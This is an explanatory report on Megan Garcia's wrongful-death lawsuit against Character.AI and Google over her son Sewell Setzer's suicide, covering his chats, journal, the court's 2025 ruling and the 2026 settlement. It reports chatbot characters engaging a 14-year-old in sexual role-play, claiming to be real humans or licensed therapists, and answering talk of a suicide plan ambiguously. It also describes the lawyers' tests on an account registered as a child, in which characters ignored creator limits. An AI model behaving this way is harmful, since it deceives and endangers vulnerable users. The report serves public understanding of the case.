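# Megan Garcia's lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death and its settlement with Character.AI and Google

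## The people, the app and the lawsuit in outline

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit in the federal court in Orlando, Florida, over the death of Sewell Setzer III. Sewell was 14 when he died by suicide on 28 February 2024, after ten months of using Character.AI, an app and website where people talk with chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google. She alleged that Character.AI was a defective and dangerous product that caused her son's death. Tech Justice Law, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. In a wrongful death suit, a dead person's family or estate claims that someone else's fault caused the death.

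In January 2026 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no judge or jury decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. The fullest judicial statement on the case is the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), a 49-page ruling in which Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. The order, issued in May 2025, recounts Sewell's story at length but takes it from Garcia's complaint.

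### The people and the companies

Sewell was the oldest of three brothers. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he wanted to build rockets as a child and grew into a quiet, kind teenager who was six foot three and liked music. In the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, she recalls that he loved sports and did well at school until 2023, when he left the junior varsity basketball team and his grades began to fall. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist. She says she discovered only after his death that he had a relationship with a Character (the app's name for one of its chatbots) modeled on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series *Game of Thrones*.

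Garcia is a lawyer, but two outside organizations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, ran the case for her. They opened it with their *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), in which Garcia sued on her own behalf and for Sewell's estate. Tech Justice Law also names his father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a client in the suit.

The main defendant was Character Technologies, a Delaware corporation with its offices in California. Journalists, and at times the lawyers in the case, call the company "Character.AI" after its only well-known product. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in November 2021, shortly after leaving Google, where they had met.

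Both men were already prominent in AI. Metz (2023), in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, notes that Shazeer co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that writes replies by predicting likely continuations. De Freitas had created a chatbot at Google called Meena, later renamed LaMDA. Metz writes that at their own company, the two wanted an open-ended system that people could mold into whatever they liked. By the summer of 2023, investors valued the company at $1 billion.

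Google is a less obvious defendant, since it neither ran the app nor sold it under its own name. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had helped create Character.AI with money, staff and technology, and they pointed to a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024 in which Google licensed the company's LLM and rehired both founders. Google spokesman Jose Castaneda told the ABA Journal that the two companies were separate and unrelated, and that Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. The original complaint also named Google's parent company, Alphabet, but Garcia's lawyers told the court in April 2025 that they wanted to drop Alphabet from the case.

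### How Character.AI worked in 2023 and 2024

Character Technologies opened the website to the public in September 2022 and released a mobile app in May 2023. That month, according to Metz, the company reported close to 200 million visits a month and more than 10 million Characters. Users, who were mostly young, could talk with Albert Einstein, the video game character Mario, a dozen versions of Elon Musk or a piece of cheese. According to the May 2025 order, the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and Sewell downloaded it on 14 April 2023. That date is before the May release, so if Metz is right about the release, Sewell probably began on the website.

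A user could pick an existing Character and start typing, or make a new one. Making one took little effort: *Character Book*, the company's guide for creators, advertised a quick mode that needed less than a minute. Garcia's lawyers describe the form that a creator filled in, relying largely on the company's own instructions:

- The **name** could do much of the work by itself if it was a famous one. A Character named Albert Einstein might answer in Einstein's manner even when its creator supplied little else.
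- The **tagline** was a single line that told other users who or what the Character was.
- The **description** gave more detail, in up to 500 characters of text.
- The **greeting** was the message that opened each conversation. If the creator left it blank, the user had to write first.
- The **definition** was the longest field and, by the company's own warning, the hardest to understand. It could hold any text, but creators mostly used it for sample dialogue, writing a speaker's name, a colon and then a line of speech.

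The creator could add a picture and a voice, and then chose whether everyone, only people with a link, or only the creator could use the character.

Users could also write a persona, an identity for their own side of the conversation, with whatever details and preferences they liked. Sewell had several, including "Daenero" and "Jaeden Targaryen", and the Characters addressed him by those names.

The company's LLM used these fields as background and composed new replies in every conversation. *Character Book* lists four influences on what a Character would write next: the fields that its creator had filled in, feedback from earlier conversations (star ratings, for example), the user's persona, and the conversation so far. The conversation so far could easily outweigh the creator's fields. In the guide's example, a Character carefully built to play a word game may go along when the user changes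 the subject.

The creator of a Character wrote at most its opening line, and the LLM generated all its later messages. The app showed the creator's name beside a greeting because, the company explained, "the system did not generate this text". Creators could see how many people had used a Character, but the company's help pages told users that creators could never read the conversations.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project also alleged that the LLM often failed to follow creators' instructions, so that a Character might behave sexually even when its creator had told it not to. They cited tests they began in June 2024 with an account registered to a 13-year-old, but no court ever examined those tests. The claim that the LLM wrote the replies is much better supported, since the company's own guide describes the same arrangement. Authorship mattered because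 a US statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. Garcia's lawyers wanted to establish from the start that the words in Sewell's chats came from Character Technologies, not from another user.

In July 2023 Metz found a disclaimer at the top of the app's screen reminding users that everything Characters say is "made up".

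Character.AI was free to use. In May 2023 the company added a subscription, c.ai+, at $9.99 a month, which was then its only source of revenue. Subscribers skipped the waiting room that appeared when the servers were busy, received faster replies and got new features early. For example, subscribers could hear Characters speak from November 2023, and other users could from about March 2024. Sewell subscribed at some point, according to the May 2025 order.

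The fees probably covered only a small part of the cost. Garcia's lawyers put the number of subscribers at about 139,000, which would bring in roughly $1.4 million a month, against operating costs of $30 million. They gave the subscriber count "on information and belief", which lawyers use for claims their client believes but cannot yet prove. The phrase appears throughout the complaint, often in the passages about Google.

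### The stages of a civil case

A civil case in a US federal court begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (here Garcia) sets out what she says happened and which laws she says the defendants broke. Garcia later amended hers twice. A complaint is not evidence. It may quote real documents, as Garcia's quoted her son's messages, but it gives only one side's account of what happened.

The defendants can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the complaint gives no legal ground to sue. In deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, but does not have to accept legal conclusions. The facts must make the claim plausible, meaning that a court could reasonably infer from them that the defendant is liable. Conway applied this standard in her May 2025 order, so when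 she writes there that "Sewell became addicted to the app", she is repeating an allegation that she had to assume was true. Both founders also objected to the court's power over them as out-of-state defendants. On that kind of objection, each side may submit sworn statements.

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. But the trial judge may allow an immediate (interlocutory) appeal if the ruling depends on a controlling and debatable question of law and a quick answer might significantly speed up the case, according to FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE is a free-speech group that supported the company on this point. Character Technologies and Google asked for an immediate appeal, and Conway refused.

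The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. Discovery is usually a plaintiff's first chance to see a company's internal records. Garcia's side had received some material by September 2025, when she told the senators that her lawyers had reviewed further messages from the last minutes of Sewell's life, but she had not been allowed to read them because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

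At trial, a jury, or a judge if there is no jury, hears the evidence and decides what happened. The plaintiff in a civil case has to show that her account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal case. Garcia asked for a jury in her first complaint. If the case had gone to trial, the jurors would have had to decide whether the app was defective and whether it caused Sewell's death.

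A settlement can end a case at any of these stages. The two sides agree on terms, often including a payment, and the plaintiff gives up her claims. The court does not have to decide who was right, and a defendant can settle without admitting fault. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. The parties first reported a settlement in principle, which meant they still had to write and sign the final papers. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finish the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case.

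### Timeline

- **14 April 2023:** Sewell begins using Character.AI, according to Garcia's amended complaint.
- **28 February 2024:** Sewell dies. (The May 2025 order misprints the year as 2025.)
- **22 October 2024:** Garcia files her complaint, by the court's stamp on its pages. The suit becomes public the next day, which is the starting date in Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, a litigation tracker.
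- **9 November 2024:** Garcia files her first amended complaint, the version on which Conway later rules.
- **24 January 2025:** Character Technologies moves to dismiss that complaint.
- **28 April 2025:** Conway hears oral argument on the defendants' motions.
- **21 May 2025:** The court files Conway's order, signed the day before, which grants the motions in part and denies them in part.
- **1 July 2025:** Garcia files her second amended complaint.
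- **15 July 2025:** MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports Conway's refusal of an early appeal.
- **7 January 2026:** A court filing discloses what the parties call a "mediated settlement in principle", in words that AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) quotes.
- **12 October 2026:** Character Technologies files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets, as it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

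## What the messages, journal and police report record

The public account of Sewell's ten months on Character.AI comes from chats that his mother recovered after he died, a journal from his bedroom, a police report, details of his schooling and therapy, and his parents' memories. Garcia's lawyers included some of this material in their complaint. New York Times reporters added more, especially Barron (2025), whose magazine article *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* quotes several chats for the first time. Both the complaint and the article leave out a great deal, because the lawyers chose excerpts to support a lawsuit and Barron chose passages for a magazine story.

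In the United States, anyone who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

### April to December 2023

Sewell turned 14 on 31 March 2023. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project say he first used Character.AI on 14 April, but only "on information and belief". In the May 2025 order, Conway repeats the date without that qualification.

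Some of Setzer's early chats were with a Character called Mrs. Barnes, a teacher, and at least one turned into sexual role-play. In the first few months he also talked with a Character labeled as a therapist. He told it, "No one loves me or likes me," and according to Barron it replied with soothing platitudes about loneliness.

Setzer's parents described the first signs of trouble. Garcia's lawyers wrote that by May or June he had become withdrawn, spent more time alone in his room and seemed to think little of himself. He also gave up basketball. His parents didn't know about the app at the time and connected the changes with it only after his death.

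That summer he began talking with the Daenerys Character almost every day. Barron quotes him telling it that he was falling in love, and the Character replying in similar terms. Many of these conversations were sexual, and the complaint includes screenshots of sexual exchanges with other Characters too. Garcia's lawyers say that the app initiated such exchanges and that Sewell had mentioned his age in his chats. Barron writes that sometimes the Character turned the conversation sexual and sometimes Sewell did.

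The school's records are firmer evidence, because the school made them at the time and for its own purposes. Sewell received his first demerit on 31 August 2023 for falling asleep in class, and Barron found that he had spent a very long session on Character.AI the day before. He received two more demerits in September and seven in October, for lateness, talking, inappropriate behavior and leaving class without permission. Garcia's lawyers count six citations for lateness and blame severe sleep loss, which they attribute to the app, but the lateness records don't show what kept him awake. The August incident supports their explanation best, because the long session came the day before the demerit.

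On a family beach trip in September, Setzer did not want to swim or even leave the hotel room. The same month, he told another therapist Character, named "Are-you-feeling-okay", that he might kill himself. It asked him not to, mentioned the happy times he would miss, and suggested he talk with family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He answered, "You really don't understand."

That reply complicates two statements by Garcia's side, because it shows that at least one Character pointed Setzer toward people and a hotline. Her lawyers wrote in the complaint that the defendants "failed to offer help or notify his parents" when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Garcia told the senators that when her son confided such thoughts, the chatbot never said that it was not human and that he should talk to a person who could help. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at Character Technologies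 alerted an adult, in September or later.

Late in 2023 Sewell began paying for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a cash card meant for snacks from the school vending machines. Barron adds that his parents loaded the card with $20 a month. They never checked the statements because the sums were small.

Sewell's parents had the passcode to his phone and went through his social media for an explanation, but found nothing that worried them much. Garcia suspected bullying or trouble with a girl. According to Barron, they also wondered whether he was struggling with his Asperger's, a form of autism, and sent him to a therapist.

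Setzer attended five therapy sessions in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, discussed social media addiction with his parents, and advised that he spend less time on social media. According to Garcia's lawyers, the therapist, the only clinician who examined him, did not know that he used Character.AI. The diagnosis is therefore good evidence that he was in difficulty, but it does not show whether or how much the app contributed. The claim that the app was the source of his condition comes from the lawyers.

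### "Coming home" and the question about a plan

Late in 2023, Sewell also began to write about "coming home" to Daenerys. In a chat that Barron quotes, Sewell apologized for taking so long and promised that everything would be all right once they were together. The Character urged him to "come home" as quickly as possible. The chat soon returned to romance, and the Character asked him not to take an interest in other women.

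Conway quoted a similar conversation from Garcia's amended complaint in the May 2025 order. Sewell first promises the Character that he won't do something, "Just for you, Dany." He says that the world he is in is cruel and that he is meaningless in it, but that he will "keep living and trying to get back to you". He then asks the Character not to hurt itself "either". The Character promises, and in return asks him to stay faithful to it and to ignore the romantic or sexual interest of other women.

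The order does not include the message before his promise, but the word "either" suggests that the Character had asked him not to hurt himself. He says explicitly that he will keep living. It is less clear what he meant by getting back to Daenerys, but in this passage it is something he will attempt while alive.

The two passages may well come from a single conversation, because the Character's request about other women is worded the same in both. The match is not conclusive, since an LLM can repeat itself. If they do come from one conversation, the Character told him to "come home" in the same conversation in which he promised it that he would go on living. That would make it hard to treat every mention of home as a coded reference to death.

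The earlier of the two exchanges at the center of the lawsuit, which the complaint does not date, is openly about suicide. According to Garcia's lawyers, the Daenerys Character asked Sewell whether he "had a plan". He said that he was considering something but did not know whether it would work or spare him pain. The Character replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." The lawyers add that after Sewell first mentioned suicide, the Character repeatedly brought it up in the same conversation.

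The exchange is clearly about suicide, but the reply is ambiguous. Taken literally, it tells a boy that his doubts should not hold him back, which is how Garcia's side reads it. Because of the double negative, it may instead be the LLM's garbled version of the opposite message, that this was no reason to go through with it. The 14-year-old reading it had only the words on the screen to go on. The lines around the reply would help to decide between the two readings.

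Barron describes a conversation from that winter that may be the same one. Sewell told the Character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. It asked why the hell he would do that and wrote that it would die if it lost him. He said he hated himself. The Character expressed dismay and asked whether he had a plan. He answered with a fantasy set in the world of *Game of Thrones*, and within minutes the conversation was sexual again. His answer about the plan differs from the one in the complaint, so Barron and the lawyers may be quoting different parts of one long chat, or two separate chats.

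Barron also found that, across the logs, the Character tried to talk Sewell out of suicide when he used words such as "kill" or "suicide". In one case it wrote that it could never forgive itself if he ended his life. But when he wrote that he was trying to get to the Character and would see it soon, it encouraged him, writing "just … get here." Barron attributes the difference to the way an LLM predicts each reply from the words that came before.

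In Barron's account, the Character discouraged suicide when Setzer mentioned it explicitly but encouraged him when he used the language of their story. This record is more mixed than the complaint or Garcia's testimony suggests, but it is hardly reassuring. Barron based this reading on selected chats, and a count of all the messages could strengthen or weaken it.

### The phone and the journal

On Friday 23 February 2024, Sewell talked back to a teacher and said he was trying to get kicked out. The school put him on behavioral probation, which Barron describes as one step short of expulsion. His parents took away his phone and told him he would not get it back until the school year ended in May. They had taken it before, but never for so long.

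His mother thought he took it well. He watched television that weekend and spent time in his room. According to her lawyers, she learned only later that he had tried to reach Character.AI on her Kindle and then on her work computer. Before then, when his parents took his phone at night or as a punishment, he would sneak it back or look for an old device. Once he borrowed his mother's computer for real schoolwork and also used it to create a new email address and a new Character.AI account.

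In his journal entry for 23 February, Setzer described how much it hurt to have "Dany" always in his thoughts and said he would do anything to get back to her. In an earlier, undated entry, he said that he could not go a day without her and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". In another, he listed things he was grateful for, including his life, not being lonely and his experiences with Daenerys.

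Sewell wrote these words in private, and they are strong evidence that he was deeply attached to the Daenerys Character. They also suggest that he thought it suffered when he was away. Garcia's lawyers go further and say he lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys was not real. The journal gives that claim some support, but a boy can write about a fictional character as though she were alive and still know, at least some of the time, that she is not.

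Barron quotes later passages in which Sewell wrote about "shifting". He wrote that he stayed in his room because there he began to detach from "reality" and felt more at peace and closer to Dany. He hoped to "heal soon, and shift soon". In one entry he wrote "I will shift to Westeros today", referring to the setting of *Game of Thrones*. In his last entry, he repeated a shorter version of that sentence down a whole page.

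In some entries, Setzer seems to have meant something other than suicide by "shift". He described detaching from reality as something he was already doing in his bedroom, and he put shifting next to healing. He also lived for several days after writing that he would shift "today". The word may have come to mean dying by the end, but he does not say so in the published passages.

Garcia first read the journal as another case of screen addiction, with her son in withdrawal. She told Barron that after spending more time with the journal and the chats, she came to think he had been grieving for someone who existed in his mind.

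### The last messages and the police report

Sewell spent Monday and Tuesday evening at his father's home while the phone stayed at his mother's. On Wednesday 28 February he came back, searched for the phone and found it.

*Can AI, and our robot stories, be blamed for a teen's suicide?* (Roose, 2024), the first New York Times report on the case, opens with messages from that day in which Sewell and the Character tell each other "I miss you". The better-known messages came last, and Conway's order reproduces them from the amended complaint. Sewell promised to come home and said how much he loved Dany. The Character called him Daenero, one of his personas, and wrote, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The Character answered, "... please do my sweet king".

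He then shot himself, and he died in hospital about an hour later.

When Sewell asked about coming home immediately, the Character explicitly encouraged him to, but neither of them mentioned death. Reading the exchange as encouragement to suicide requires inferring what "home" meant from what happened next or from the earlier conversations. Within the role-play, a lover asking an absent king to return is an ordinary line, and the two had written similar lines months before. The Character had also taken part in conversations in which Sewell spoke openly of killing himself. The published excerpts don't show whether the LLM still had access to those messages that evening.

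There is better evidence of what Sewell himself meant. He was probably referring to his own death when he wrote that he could come home right now. The day after he died, a sheriff's detective told Garcia what a search of his phone had found. According to Barron, Character.AI was the last app open, and Sewell's web searches before his death showed he was preparing for it. The searches don't show how the Character's replies affected a decision he may already have been making.

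Garcia's lawyers, citing the police report, state that Sewell's last act was to log on to Character.AI and tell Dany he was coming home. They also cite a supplementary report, dated 14 June 2024, on how his mother had hidden the phone. The police determined that his stepfather had stored the gun in compliance with Florida law. The police report is useful mainly because it comes from outside the family and the lawsuit.

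Accounts of the timing vary. According to the complaint, he injured himself "just seconds" after the final reply. Conway wrote that it was "moments" after, and Garcia told the Senate that she found him minutes after the reply.

### What is missing

Garcia had never heard of Character.AI until the detective described it to her. Her son's iCloud account was linked to hers, and over the next two months she reset his password, reached his Character.AI profile and recovered some of his conversations. The Star's *Can AI be blamed for a teen’s suicide?* (2024), a reprint of Roose's report, includes a photograph of one of these conversations on her laptop. The newspaper therefore seems to have first seen the chats at least partly through the family, which makes its reporting less independent of the lawsuit than it might appear.

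Garcia recovered an incomplete record. Her lawyers knew of two usernames and three personas (Jaeden Targaryen, Aegon and Daenero) and warned that there might be others. Exhibit A to the complaint was what they called a full transcript of one conversation with Daenerys. The rest of their evidence from the app was excerpts, several dated only "sometime prior to his death".

Some of the messages are also labeled "edited", which the app apparently added when a user rewrote a Character's reply. Some of the words under a Character's name in these messages may therefore be Sewell's own. The lawyers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful than the edited ones. They said that none of the screenshots in the complaint had been altered unless the label was visible, and that the defendants should have the originals.

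During discovery, Garcia's side obtained spreadsheets of evidence about Sewell's chats and used them in a filing of 8 September 2025, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. The filing describes a message that Sewell sent to a Character "just minutes before he took his own life" and calls it the most significant evidence so far. The message is blacked out in the public copy and is among those that the company's trade-secret claim kept from Garcia. She had read many of her son's chats by then, so it is unclear why the withheld messages were not in the account she had opened. They may have been in another account.

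According to the same filing, Sewell "created characters" which produced sexually explicit exchanges and messages encouraging suicide and self-harm. The complaint a year earlier had described him only as talking with Characters. The filing does not specify which ones he made, or whether they included the Daenerys of the last messages. This would matter for judging the replies, because a creator's instructions influenced what a Character wrote.

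A complete log with times, original replies and account names would settle many of these points. Character Technologies was in the best position to produce one, but the case ended before one came out in open court.

### How the two sides described the record in public

In its press release announcing the suit, the Tech Justice Law Project made the strongest version of the case. It said Garcia had evidence of a chatbot posing as a licensed therapist, "actively encouraging suicidal ideation" and holding sexual conversations that would be abuse if a human adult had started them. The public excerpts support what it said about the sexual conversations. Conway's order also mentions a Character presented as a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talking treatment). The claim about encouragement is fair for the reply about the plan, if that reply is read literally,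 but it is too simple as a description of all the chats about suicide, because other replies told him not to do it.

Roose's report, also published as The New York Times' *Can a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide*, quotes Character Technologies as saying it took users' safety very seriously and was always looking for ways to develop the platform. A company representative named Ruoti said its rules prohibited "the promotion or depiction of self-harm and suicide" and that it would add safety features for underage users. Ruoti would not say how many users were under 18, but said "Gen Z and younger millennials" made up a significant part of the community.

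Character.AI later told the podcast Machines Like Us, for its episode *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, that it did not comment on pending litigation. It also said it had launched a separate model for teenagers, with stricter limits on what a Character could write. None of these statements addressed what the Daenerys Character had written to Sewell.

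## The design faults alleged and the claims built on them

Garcia's lawyers sued over how Character Technologies designed and sold Character.AI, and they used Sewell's messages mainly as evidence of design faults. In their first complaint, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project made eleven claims. Four are the usual claims against a manufacturer, alleging defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability, which applies even to a careful maker, and negligence, which requires carelessness. Another four are negligence per se (breaking a law that protects people like the victim), deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The remaining three, including wrongful death, depend on the others and seek damages for what Sewell and his family suffered.

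In her May 2025 order, Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim in the amended complaint of November 2024 and let the other claims go forward. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) describes the amended complaint as only slightly changed from the original.

### Human-like design

While a Character's reply was being generated, the app showed three dots beside its name, as messaging apps do when a person is typing. Characters' messages also included "Uhm", "Heh" and stutters that suggested nervousness. Garcia's lawyers argued that Character Technologies had programmed these features to make users feel that someone was there. The dots were certainly a design choice, but the speech patterns may not have been, because an LLM trained on human conversation may pick them up without anyone intending it.

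The lawyers also objected to the voices. Character Technologies emailed Sewell in January 2024 to announce that Characters could speak, and the lawyers inferred from the emails that he used the feature. The company added two-way voice calls in June 2024, after his death, so the calls can only be evidence of the direction in which it was taking the design.

A more serious allegation is that, when asked, many Characters, perhaps most, insisted they were real people and denied being chatbots. The lawyers' wording also covers a Character that insists it is whoever it portrays. A chatbot that stays in role as Daenerys is less troubling than one that tells a worried child a human is typing, and the complaint doesn't always separate the two.

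To explain why they considered the app's design defective, Garcia's lawyers borrowed a distinction from Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen. He separates low-risk anthropomorphic design, which makes a technology more useful while deceiving people as little as possible, from high-risk design, which adds little usefulness but can deceive and manipulate. The lawyers put Character.AI in the high-risk group and said the company wanted users to stay longer and reveal more about themselves. The distinction is harder to apply to a role-playing app than to a banking assistant, because a human manner is much of what users of a role-playing app want.

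The lawyers' best document on this point is a research paper about Google's chatbot LaMDA, co-written by Shazeer and De Freitas. According to the paper, people tend to bring social expectations to machines that behave like humans, "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". This is good evidence that both founders knew of the risk before they launched Character.AI. It helps less with the claim that the app deceived Sewell, because it implies that a user can become attached without being fooled.

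The deception claim was brought under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which requires a plaintiff to show that a deceptive or unfair practice caused actual damages. Garcia sought the cost of the subscription and of her son's therapy and hospital care, among other things. Because the claim resembled fraud, her lawyers also had to specify who had misled whom, how, and what the defendants had gained.

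Character Technologies replied that the complaint did not show that the alleged deception had harmed Sewell. Conway disagreed, pointing to the Characters that insisted they were real and to the allegation that Sewell, like many children his age, could not understand that Daenerys was not real. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence of what he believed, and his journal could support either side.

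### Characters posing as therapists

Garcia's lawyers pointed to the therapist Characters Sewell had confided in and to ShaneCBA, a "licensed CBT therapist" that had had at least 27.4 million chats by 30 August 2024. They believed some of those chats were Sewell's.

In August 2024, one of the lawyers' testers opened an account as a 13-year-old, and the app featured a Character called "Mental Health Helper". When the tester asked whether it was a real doctor, it answered that it was a real person and not a bot.

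A user may well have chosen the title "licensed CBT therapist". The answer to the tester is stronger evidence against the company because its own LLM generated it and the app had shown that Character to a child's account. Shazeer also knew that people used Characters as therapists. He said in an August 2023 interview that users often told the company a video game character was now their "new therapist".

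In their deceptive practices claim, the lawyers accused the company of practicing psychotherapy without a license, which Florida prohibits. For comparison, they cited the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 action against DoNotPay, a company that sold AI legal help without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. They alleged, on information and belief, that Character Technologies had neither tested its therapist Characters against human therapists nor hired any therapists to do so.

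Conway accepted that the professional labels could be deceptive, but noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed these Characters were licensed. She therefore tied his injury to the human-like design in general. If the case had continued, Garcia would have needed to connect the therapist allegations more firmly to Sewell.

### Sexual content and negligence per se

In her Senate testimony, Garcia said that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages would be in prison. The corresponding civil claim is negligence per se, under which breaking a law can itself count as negligence if the law was meant to protect a certain group from a certain harm and a member of that group suffers that harm.

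This claim relied on the Florida Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act. The section Conway examined applies to a person who intentionally simulates sexual activity live over an internet service and knows, or should know, that a victim under 16 is viewing it. Character Technologies answered that the complaint described no simulated sexual activity. Conway cited two messages, a request that Sewell stay faithful and a description of a kiss. She noted that neither side had offered more than conclusory statements about whether such messages met the definition, and she let the claim stand.

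After that ruling, a court would still have had to decide whether text from an LLM fits the statute, which refers to "a person" who acts "intentionally" and "live". Garcia's side would also have had to show whose intention counted, since no employee wrote the messages. Her lawyers invoked the same statute in September 2025, this time against Shazeer personally, in a brief that Garcia attached to her testimony.

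The lawyers also treated the sexual content as a design fault. They argued that an LLM trained on large amounts of explicit material will tend to reproduce it unless its maker adds strong safeguards, and they alleged that minors had no setting to exclude such content. Character Technologies had a filter by August 2024. In one test it blocked replies eight times, but the rest of the conversation stayed sexual. The lawyers took this as proof that the company could recognize such material and could have stopped it. That inference is reasonable for August 2024 but weaker for 2023, when Sewell began using the app. App Store reviewers complained in the summer of 2024 that the company had recently changed its filter settings and that the app had been far more graphic before.

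### The 12+ rating and the missing age checks

Garcia's lawyers alleged that Apple's App Store rated Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and over until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. They based that date on one-star reviews by younger users who had just lost access. They alleged, on information and belief, that Character Technologies had obtained the lower rating by misrepresenting the app's content. They also said the lower rating convinced many parents that the app was safe and let the app bypass certain parental controls.

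The app also had no real age check, since users only had to type in a date of birth. The August tester entered the date exactly 13 years before the day of the test, which the lawyers called a well-known sign of a false birthday, and the app accepted it.

These allegations are easier to prove than most of the others, but they apply only partly to Sewell. He was 14, old enough for a 12+ app and for the minimum age of 13, so an accurate age check would have let him in. The missing check matters to his case only if the company should have excluded all minors, as the lawyers argued, or given them a different app. The lawyers' repeated allegation that the company marketed to children under 13 does not apply to him.

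### Failure to warn

Users saw one warning, a reminder that everything Characters say is made up. The lawyers called it small and deliberately hard to see, and complained that Characters contradicted it by claiming to be real. It also did not warn parents about the dangers the lawyers alleged, such as addiction, sexual exploitation and self-harm.

Under Florida law, a plaintiff who claims failure to warn must show that the missing warning was a proximate cause of the injury. The claim fails if the plaintiff ignored the warnings she had or already knew the risks. The defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology, turned on parental restrictions or usually read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and she found it enough at this stage that Garcia said she would have kept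 her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

The defendants could have made their point again at trial, and more strongly. Garcia first heard of Character.AI after her son's death, so a warning inside the app would have reached Sewell but probably not her. Her argument about the store rating is stronger, because parental controls can block an app by its rating without a parent reading anything. But she would have needed to show that he used a device with those controls switched on.

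### A minor's data and unjust enrichment

Character Technologies' terms of service gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to use what people typed and to pass it on to others. Garcia's lawyers alleged that the company used Sewell's most private conversations, including sexual ones, to train its LLM, and that data from children was valuable because it was hard to get.

They based the unjust enrichment claim on this data and on his subscription fees. To succeed on such a claim, a plaintiff must show that they gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant knowingly kept it, and that keeping it would be unfair. The company said Sewell had received premium features for his money. Garcia disavowed any contract her son might have made as a minor. Conway would not conclude at that early stage of the case that access to the app was adequate compensation for his data.

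Google separately objected that it had received nothing directly from Sewell. Conway agreed that better models trained on users' data would be too indirect a benefit, but said Google's alleged access to the data itself might qualify. She added that discovery might show this allegation to be untrue.

Sewell paid for only a few months, so the fees were small, but the lawyers also sought remedies that could have affected the company much more. The modest ones included an account of how the company had collected and used minors' data, labels on any such data it collected in future, and limits on using the data in training. The most severe was "algorithmic disgorgement", an order to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Such an order might have forced the company to delete the LLM on which it had built its business. Conway did not rule on any of these remedies in May 2025.

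### The claim Conway dismissed

Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires extreme and outrageous conduct that causes severe distress. Garcia brought this claim over her own suffering, arguing that the defendants had recklessly released a dangerous product to children and collected their data. Conway dismissed the claim and did not allow her to amend it.

Conway gave two reasons. First, Florida courts set a very high standard for outrageous conduct and typically require offensive physical contact, while all of Sewell's interactions took place through electronic devices. Second, the conduct must be aimed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Conway cited a Florida case in which parents lost the same kind of claim because they were not present when someone sexually abused their daughter and learned of it only later. The second reason would have defeated Garcia's claim even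 if the app's conduct had been outrageous. The dismissal therefore reveals little about Conway's view of the underlying facts, most of which remained in the case under other claims.

### The lawyers' tests

Garcia's lawyers supported several of these allegations with tests of their own, which took about two hours in all. They used two accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old. In June 2024 the first tester created three Characters and gave each an instruction:

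- **Beth Dutton**, from the television series *Yellowstone*, was never to fall in love, kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the Character described kissing the tester.
- **Maggie Lawson** was never to agree to tell a story. When the tester asked for one about Montana, it told one immediately.
- **Clean Talker** was never to curse. It produced a list of curse words on request. In a fresh chat it was reluctant at first, then supplied some anyway.

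Also in June, the tester wrote to a Character, "I don't want to be here anymore." The Character had expressed worry that something bad might happen, but it told the tester to come to its reality. Sewell's aunt also tried the app after his death, and the lawyers said a Character ignored her mention of suicide and turned the conversation sexual.

The second tester spent just under an hour in August chatting with Characters the app recommended. Two of the conversations became sexual. In one of them, the tester wrote 80 words and the app generated 4,135. Other Characters gave advice about hiding drugs from parents.

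The tests show that Character.AI could produce these replies on an account registered as a child's. One clear example is enough to show this, and the lawyers recorded the August session on video. Had Character Technologies promised that such replies were impossible, the tests would have disproved it.

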